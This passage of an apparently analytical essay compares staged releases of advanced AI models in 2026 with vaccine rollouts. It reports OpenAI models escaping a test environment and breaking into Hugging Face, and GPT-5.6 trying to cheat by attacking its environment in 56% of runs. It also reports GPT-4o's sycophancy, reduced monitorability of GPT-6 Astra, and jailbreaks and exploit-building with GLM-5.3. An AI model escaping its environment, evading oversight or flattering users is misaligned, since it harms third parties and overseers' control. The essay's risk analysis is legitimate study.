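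Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. The company said that if regulators withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release new models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

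Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the evidence. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security specialist and former Facebook chief security officer, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports him saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. His outside view carries some weight because Anthropic had run the comparison between models itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

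There was still a case for a short pause. On 12 June officials could not be sure that the bypass was as narrow as it looked, and a hosted model can be switched back on. US regulators used similar reasoning in March 2010, when they advised doctors to stop using Rotarix because it contained pig virus DNA, although they had no evidence of harm. But those regulators announced what they had found, which let doctors and scientists evaluate it. Anthropic also needed very little time to check whether older models could do the same thing. The uncertainty might have justified withholding the model for a few days, but it only weakly justifies doing so for nearly three weeks.

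On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Officials trusted these users, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was back in use while the more protected version was still offline.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

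The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developer already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against a method nobody had tried. It is also unclear whether the government required that level or would have accepted a lower one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

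The dispute arose because Anthropic and the government disagreed about what counted as failure. Anthropic had treated the absence of a universal jailbreak as good enough, but the government withdrew the model over a narrow jailbreak. They had not agreed on a passing standard beforehand, so each could interpret the same evidence differently.

Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first, since weaker models could do the same. Developers would use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, but Anthropic's June outline did not specify a score at which anyone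 should withdraw a model.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's abilities resembled those of Mythos.

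OpenAI began previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent names to the government and received feedback on them. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, but it objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that such a process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

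OpenAI's rules had not required a limited release. In tests on two web browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found flaws and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. It therefore fell below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. But it acknowledged that the framework's thresholds could not capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

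The company wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. About 20 approved customers could help with the second question by reporting harmless requests that the safeguards blocked.

GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. CAISI had tested it, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but the article does not list them. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

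The accounts also disagree on whether the government gave permission. Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026) reports a source's claim that the administration had approved the launch. It also reports a White House official's reply that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide on timing.

The official was right about the executive order, which rules out mandatory approval. But the government had used export controls to take Fable 5 offline, and the model was still unavailable when OpenAI made its decision. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the threat of similar treatment made the process voluntary in name only. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration on AI, likewise called it an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. The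 lack of a legal requirement does not answer their objection, because a company that expects to lose its product if it refuses a request has a strong reason to agree.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August. It presented the text to selected companies at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The companies were therefore relying mostly on memory. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed what the framework left unclear.

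People briefed on the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, carry out the review.

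The framework excludes open-weight models. This is an odd gap for safety, because developers can't withdraw these models, as they can hosted ones, if a problem emerges after the review.

It is reasonable to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because developers who knew them could train a model to do well on them, or badly. It is less clear why the government should hide the pass mark or the name of the office that makes the final decision. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's, where the published AI Act specifies when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a model and evaluate it. The American arrangement also differs from Merck's trial of RotaTeq, in which a public agency's advisers approved the stopping rules before the trial began.

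### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model met a threshold that the company had published in advance. Under its safety framework, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

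On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model during training and testing.

In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks. Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during testing.

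According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra did reach the Critical level. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

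The company then tested its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests that were disguised or used other jailbreak techniques, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6. Further layers of protection, such as classifiers, might stop the rest. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave each model very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the system around it. GPT-5.6, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

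GPT-5.6 had been on general sale since 9 July, and OpenAI designed this test only after the July break-in. The model's result is a warning that a model can pass every test its developer has thought of and still have a weakness that a later test reveals, much as Rotarix passed its main trial with pig virus DNA probably already in it. OpenAI believes that the safeguards GPT-5.6 had in public use would have prevented the break-in, so the weakness may have mattered less to customers than one would think from the 56% result.

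OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. It planned to open a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days". It restricted the most dangerous abilities for longer, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to extend them to more Daybreak customers afterwards.

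Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the limited start would let businesses deal with weaknesses in their software. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said it would also give the company time to add computing capacity for a very large model. A few days is enough time to add computers, but hardly enough to repair much software.

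OpenAI submitted Astra to the government before release. When Forlini asked what the review involved, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a good partnership and declined to give details.

Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called the decline serious, said that improving monitorability was a research priority, and released the model. The release may have been defensible, since Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. But the company did not say what level of decline, if any, would have stopped the launch.

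Anthropic released updated models with revised safeguards on 1 September, partly because developers had complained that the old safeguards interfered with their work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer that tested a model on a limited group for 24 months, as the malaria vaccine pilots did in their areas, would have replaced the model many times before the results came in.

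### What allowed each expansion

The table compares the four decisions to widen access in 2026.

| Release and length of limited stage | Who chose the first users | What testers measured | What allowed wider access | Announced beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 9 weeks | Anthropic | Hacking ability; resistance to jailbreaks | Anthropic judged its new safeguards robust | A general condition, with no pass mark |
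| Return of Fable 5, 19 days offline | The government approved the organisations that regained Mythos 5 | Whether a new classifier stopped the reported bypass | The government lifted export controls | No |
| GPT-5.6, 13 days | OpenAI proposed customers and the government approved them | Hacking ability; strength of safeguards; disruption to ordinary work | Government testing and talks, then OpenAI's launch | No |
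| GPT-6 Astra, planned to last days | OpenAI, through its Daybreak programme | Hacking ability; refusals; respect for limits on its actions | OpenAI judged the risk low enough, after a government review | A threshold for stronger safeguards, but no pass mark for them |

Astra's release came closest to an evaluation gate. OpenAI had published the Critical threshold well before it knew how the model would perform. When Astra reached it, the company delayed work it would otherwise have done, even though the delay set it back against its competitors.

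However, the threshold determined only how dangerous a model had to be before it needed stronger safeguards. The decision to release depended on whether those safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI judged for itself that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers can't tell from the company's announcement whether a refusal rate of 80%, for example, would have been sufficient. The safety board in the RotaTeq trial, by comparison, knew exactly how many more cases would put the vaccine over the safety limit.

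Government involvement brought in testers who did not work for the developer, which is valuable because a company has an interest in passing its own tests. But it did not make the conditions any clearer, and it made some decisions depend on private negotiations between executives and officials. A customer left off the list for GPT-5.6 had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. RUSI points out that early access can be a commercial advantage, so whoever picks the first users also favours some businesses over others.

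### How much did defenders gain?

Project Glasswing had the clearest purpose of these limited stages, and its success should be the easiest to check. If defenders used the time well, they should have fixed a large share of the flaws the model found.

Some repairs came quickly. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison traced the repair to 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced the project. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

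The later record is less encouraging. In November, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine published the figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed flaws make up about 4% of the total:

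217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) = 4.3%

If maintainers had fixed those 217 at a steady rate over the seven months since April, they would have fixed about 31 a month. At that rate, fixing the other 4,866 would take 13 years.

The situation is probably better than this. Maintainers may fix flaws before anyone updates the ledger, and the large companies in the project may have fixed many in their own products without listing them there. The count also gives every flaw equal weight, although one in a widely used operating system matters more than a hundred in obscure programs. If maintainers fixed the worst problems first, 4% of the flaws could account for much more than 4% of the danger.

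Even so, people could not repair flaws as fast as the model found them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, was already spending hours a day on security reports in the spring. Many were written with AI, and many were good. A model that finds flaws faster adds to that backlog. Funding for maintainers might reduce it, and so might the clearinghouse that the June executive order set up to check reported flaws and prioritize repairs.

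A software fix also protects only those who install it. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A hospital that installs updates once a month could therefore be in more danger just after a fix comes out than before.

Anthropic could hold back only its own model, which limited the head start more than the release of Fable 5 in June did. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep its hacking abilities from the public. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks, and GPT-5.6 became generally available, with its own safeguards, 93 days after Glasswing began. Around the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the Chinese security company 360 announced a tool that it said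 was equal to Mythos.

If Anthropic had promised to keep its model restricted until maintainers had fixed half of the reported flaws, it would still have been waiting in November, according to VulnCheck's count. By then, its competitors had been selling comparable models for months. This condition would have measured whether the restricted stage had achieved its purpose, which Anthropic's condition about its own safeguards did not. But it would have given defenders much extra time only if other developers had accepted it too.

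## Why can AI harm spread beyond the people given access?

When a health ministry limits a vaccine to a few infants, it also limits how many the vaccine can injure. A developer gets weaker protection from limiting an AI model to a few users, because one of them can misuse it to harm many people who have never used it, and the damage can continue after the developer shuts the model off.

### Why intussusception is self-limiting

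Intussusception after rotavirus vaccination has four features that keep the total small:

- It strikes only the vaccinated infant, because a blocked bowel is not contagious.
- One dose can cause it at most once.
- It usually appears within days.
- New cases end soon after vaccination ends.

The total harm is therefore a simple product:

total harm = doses × risk per dose

A first phase of 78,500 infants would cause about 8 cases at RotaShield's rate, counting one dose per infant for simplicity, and a phase half that size would cause about 4. Officials do not know a new vaccine's risk in advance, but whatever worst plausible risk they assume, halving the first phase halves the worst total. The number of cases also cannot exceed the number of doses.

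Because intussusception appears soon after vaccination, officials can stop a rollout in time. If it had taken five years to appear, Mexico could have vaccinated five birth cohorts, or about ten million infants, before seeing the first case.

### How AI misuse differs

An AI model can harm people who don't use it, as an experiment on the Firefox web browser shows. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at Epoch AI, a research organisation, had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published the model's weights in August 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, often publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out what flaws they repaired, then built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they didn't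 click on anything.

The attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, although the team had spent over $100,000 on research and preparation. Firefox has about 200 million users. If a criminal lured one in 10,000 of them to a page carrying the attack before they received the update, there would be 20,000 victims, even if none of them had heard of GLM-5.3.

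The harm could also come late. A thief might keep stolen passwords for months before using them. Shutting down the model would not return the passwords, erase the attack code or make other criminals forget a published method.

A formula for misuse therefore needs another factor:

total harm = users × share who misuse × victims per misuser

Suppose one user in 10,000 is a misuser who can harm a million people (again, these numbers are invented). A first stage of 1,000 users has a 9.5% chance of including at least one misuser (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Cutting the stage to 500 users lowers that chance to 4.9%. It also halves the average harm, from 100,000 victims to 50,000, as it would with a vaccine. But a single misuser in the smaller stage could still harm a million people.

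The risk to people without access depends on what the model can do. If it only helps a misuser write fraudulent letters a little faster, each misuser will have few victims, and a small first stage will keep the total low. A small first stage gives much less assurance if the model can attack software that millions of people use. Developers can also vet users to lower the share who misuse the model, or add safeguards that limit what a misuser can do. Both measures may help more than reducing the number of users.

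People with access to AI have already misused it against outsiders. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from a consultancy that works on cyber defence, mentions a 2025 espionage campaign that, according to Anthropic, AI carried out almost entirely by itself.

The formula also leaves out harm that has no misuser, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

### Which AI harms fit the vaccine model?

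| Kind of harm | Who suffers | What remains after access ends | Fit with the vaccine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery or bad advice | Mostly users | Decisions users have already made | Good |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Mostly other people | Stolen data, attack code, published methods | Partial |
| Misuse of open weights | Mostly other people | All of these, and the model itself | Poor |
| Slow effects on work or public debate | Users and non-users alike | Lost jobs, changed habits and beliefs | Poor |

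An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is an example of harm to users themselves. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

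New harm from the update therefore stopped within about five days. OpenAI was better placed than a health ministry, which cannot take back a dose. But some effects could last. A user who quit a job with the model's encouragement would not get it back when OpenAI restored the old version, and the user's family would suffer too.

A smaller first stage would have reduced the harm roughly in proportion. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about five million.

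OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A baby with a blocked bowel usually ends up in hospital, but a user who enjoys flattery may click the thumbs-up button. Those clicks were probably part of the cause, because OpenAI had started using them as a training signal. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. The first stage limited how many people the update could affect, but it did not reveal the problem because none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

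Misuse of a hosted model only partly fits the vaccine model. The developer can stop new misuse quickly, as Anthropic could when it suspended Fable 5 for all users in June. But a criminal who had already obtained working attack code could keep using it against new victims.

Open-weight models fit the vaccine precedent poorly because the developer cannot stop even new misuse after release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting vetted security partners evaluate it for two weeks and then publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could not take the model back or stop users from removing its safeguards.

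GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone removed them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Ament and colleagues, who do not work there, met no refusals while building their Firefox attacks, which they had presented to the model as a security exercise.

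So far, publishing such a model has not caused a catastrophe. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Finding a flaw is also just one step in an attack, and someone still has to set up the web page and draw victims to it.

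Lambert then became less sure, after a rush of serious software flaws and reported hacks in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Two months without a catastrophe suggest that a typical misuser does not harm millions of people. They are much weaker evidence about the worst misuser, because a rare, very large attack could easily not happen in so short a time.

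Another reason slow effects on society fit the vaccine precedent poorly is that the harm per user can grow with the number of users. Suppose an advertising agency uses AI to do the work of half its copywriters. Those copywriters lose their jobs whether or not they use AI themselves. Most of them can find work elsewhere if only 1% of agencies do this, but not if nearly all do, and wages then fall for the copywriters who remain. A small first stage would therefore show almost none of the harm. The harm may also take years to appear, and by then a recession or a change in fashion could be an equally plausible cause.

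Public debate raises the same difficulty. The Center for AI Safety newsletter mentions research that found AI models more persuasive than expert debaters. One campaigner with such a model might change a few minds, but thousands could change which arguments everyone hears, including people who avoid AI. Withdrawing the model would not restore anyone's earlier opinions.

One benefit of vaccination, herd protection, also depends on scale. *Vaccination herd effect experience in Latin America* (DeAntonio, Amador and colleagues, 2018) explains that it appears only when enough people are vaccinated to reduce the spread of infection. The review, written partly by GSK employees, found some evidence that rotavirus vaccination had protected unvaccinated children in the region. Mexico's first step, which reached 2% to 3% of infants, was too small to show such an effect across the country.

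### Leaks between stages

In a staged release, people outside the first group are not supposed to have the product yet. In the malaria vaccine pilots, some children in areas still waiting for the vaccine received it early, but this mainly made the comparison between areas less precise. When an AI model gets out early, it may reach the people the developer meant to exclude.

Unauthorized users apparently gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that they were a handful of people in a private chat group. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from details leaked in an earlier breach. They had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a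 report of access through a contractor's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. In these accounts, the company did not confirm the details.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable. The first stage covered a few dozen organisations, but Lindner thought thousands of people inside them probably had access. If 5,000 people had access, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Lindner also inferred from the incident that China had already obtained the model, but the article gives no direct evidence.

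Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the model itself, by training a weaker model on its answers (distillation). Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports on a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. In it, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. A per-customer usage limit would therefore have had to be very tight to prevent this.

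Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. China's government later rejected similar accusations about another company, Moonshot AI. The Ministry of Commerce's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, says that the American claims lack evidence and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them. This argument is weak, because quick copying would also produce a short gap. But Anthropic competes with the company it accused, and Reuters' account does not include the evidence behind the accusation.

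Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that Mythos Preview leaked. Anthropic was not selling that model to the public in April and May, so the accounts presumably used weaker versions of Claude. Anthropic was concerned that distillation would help Chinese developers match Mythos's abilities sooner. A restricted stage offers little protection against this if the developer sells the public a model that is almost as good.

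Finally, competitors can develop the same abilities themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills leading closed models had shown four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3.

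Sometimes the gap looks even shorter. Attacking AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April. By late July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed it too, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days.

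That single result makes Kimi K3 look stronger than it was. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

The leading models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its hacking safeguards, solved a better-defended network in every completed run. OpenAI launched Astra in September. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

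Vaccines do not have this problem. If Mexico delays a vaccine in one state, a rival manufacturer's vaccine can cause the same side effect there only in infants who receive it.

### Discoveries that cannot be recalled

Some of the danger can exist before a developer releases anything. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

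Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them posed little immediate risk. The December weaknesses concern cryptography that people already rely on, although the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

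The models had no public users when they found these weaknesses, so a formula based on the number of users would estimate zero harm. Deleting the models now would not remove the danger, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and researchers at two companies know how to find them. The companies found them separately, so a third group might too. Secrecy can delay that, but only replacing the affected cryptography fixes the problem. Both companies plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

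Even that may come too late for some secrets, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until someone works out how to read them. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses would make recorded messages readable. If so, new cryptography will protect only messages sent after it is adopted.

### Vaccine harm can spread too

Some vaccines have caused harm that was harder to contain than intussusception. Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus that multiplies in the gut, and vaccinated children pass some of it on in their stool. This usually helps, because people who pick up the weakened virus can become immune. But where many people lack immunity, the virus can keep spreading and mutate until it causes paralysis again. Outbreaks that began this way paralysed more than 1,000 children in 2020.

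New cases also continued after vaccination ended. In April 2016, countries stopped routine use of the type 2 strain in oral polio vaccine, which had caused most outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio. Some vaccine-derived virus was still circulating, and children born after the change had little protection against it. Outbreaks became more common. Health authorities fought them with more type 2 vaccine, which started some new ones. In 2022, a vaccine-derived virus paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State, more than twenty years after the United States stopped using oral polio vaccine.

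With a vaccine like this, a small first phase may itself be dangerous, because a few vaccinated children surrounded by many who lack immunity give the vaccine virus more opportunity to spread than a campaign that quickly reaches nearly everyone. Multiplying the number of doses by the risk to each recipient leaves out this harm, just as multiplying the number of AI users by the risk to each user leaves out the victims of a user who is a hacker.

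Dengvaxia, Sanofi's dengue vaccine, harmed only some recipients, and it was not clear at first which ones. Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is more often severe than the first. In a child who had never had dengue, the vaccine seems to have acted like a first infection, so the child's first real infection could be as dangerous as a second.

The Philippines began giving Dengvaxia to schoolchildren in April 2016, and more than 800,000 had received at least one dose before Sanofi announced the problem in November 2017. The company had gone back to its trials and separated children who had probably had dengue from those who had not:

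| Children aged 2 to 16 | In hospital with dengue within five years, vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Had dengue before | 0.75% | 2.47% |
| Never had dengue before | 3.06% | 1.87% |

If 80% of children had already had dengue, these figures would give hospitalization rates of about 1.2% with the vaccine and 2.4% without it. The vaccine would appear to halve hospitalizations, even though it raised them by nearly two thirds among the 20% who had not had dengue.

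The Philippines suspended the programme, but this could not help children who had already been vaccinated without having had dengue. They remained at higher risk of severe illness if they later caught it, perhaps years afterwards. Public trust in other vaccines also fell, which may have contributed to a measles outbreak in 2019 and so harmed children who had never received Dengvaxia. The direct harm could not affect more children than had been vaccinated, but harm from oral polio vaccine or AI misuse can reach more people than were given the vaccine or access to the AI.

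### Defenders can reduce the harm

AI harm can also shrink after a release, even if the developer does nothing. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox by late April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Once a user installs a fix, nobody can exploit that flaw on the user's computer with any model. Such fixes reduce the number of victims per misuser in the formula for misuse.

Yet those 271 fixes did not stop GLM-5.3 from breaking into six later versions of Firefox. Its attacks on the most recent versions depended on combining a flaw that Mozilla had just fixed in its published code with another that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder, since attackers will need to find another way past the same protections.

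Faster updates also help by giving attackers less time to use a flaw. GLM-5.3's quickest attack took 12 hours. If a fix reaches users a week after Mozilla publishes the code, an attacker that fast has about six and a half days to use the flaw. Delivering the fix in two days cuts that to a day and a half, and delivering it within 12 hours leaves no time for the attack. Firefox and Google's Chrome now issue updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the code of a fix private until the update is ready.

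Some targets are also much harder to attack than others. The Epoch team spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome and failed, though it warns that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. People who use a well-defended browser and install updates promptly are safer from a misused model, though they have no say in who gets access to it.

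## What can a limited release reveal about misuse?

A limited release can show a developer which safeguards fail, which harmless requests they block and, if someone looks for it, how the model affects its users. It will probably show little about serious misuse, because few people attempt it and developers choose early users who are especially unlikely to try. When misuse does happen, nobody has records for tracing it to the model like those that let researchers link an infant's blocked bowel to a dose of rotavirus vaccine.

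### The first users

Mexico first vaccinated the infants who had the most to gain, so its first phase was a good place to look for a benefit. Nobody had reason to think these infants were less prone to intussusception than others, so a careful count of cases among them would have given a fair estimate of the risk to infants in general, though from a small sample.

The developers of the most capable models choose their first users partly because those users are unlikely to cause harm. The companies that received Mythos Preview or the preview of GPT-5.6 have contracts and reputations to lose, and their staff are very unlikely to use a model to steal from a bank. A trial without misuse among them therefore provides little evidence about what would happen in an open release. A health ministry would get a similarly reassuring result if it could identify the infants who would not develop a bowel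 obstruction and vaccinate only them.

The small size of the group makes this worse. Suppose one ordinary user in a million would attempt serious misuse, and vetting keeps out 99 of every 100 such people (both numbers are invented):

| Release | Expected misusers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 vetted users | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 ordinary users | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 million ordinary users | 3 | 5% |
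| 1 billion ordinary users | 1,000 | practically zero |

If one in a million ordinary users would misuse a model, a trial with 10,000 of them would include no misusers about 99 times in 100, whether the model was harmless or could be used to empty bank accounts. By the rule of three, the developer would need to admit about three million users for a 95% chance of including at least one misuser, and would then have to identify that person.

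Misusers also differ from other users because they keep trying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without trying to get around their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an honest user who asks once will almost certainly not see a harmful answer, but someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A hosted service might notice so many identical requests, though a patient attacker could spread them over many accounts.

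Vetting can also fail when someone steals an approved customer's access key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes data thieves who stole companies' AI access keys and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity like this could appear in a developer's records under a reputable customer's name. Three weeks is longer than the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, so a thief could have used a stolen key for the whole preview.

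### The records that vaccine researchers had

Researchers who studied rotavirus vaccines could rely on records that have only weak equivalents for AI misuse:

| Vaccine record | Closest equivalent for AI misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of doses | Developer's logs of requests | The developer has no logs for a downloaded model |
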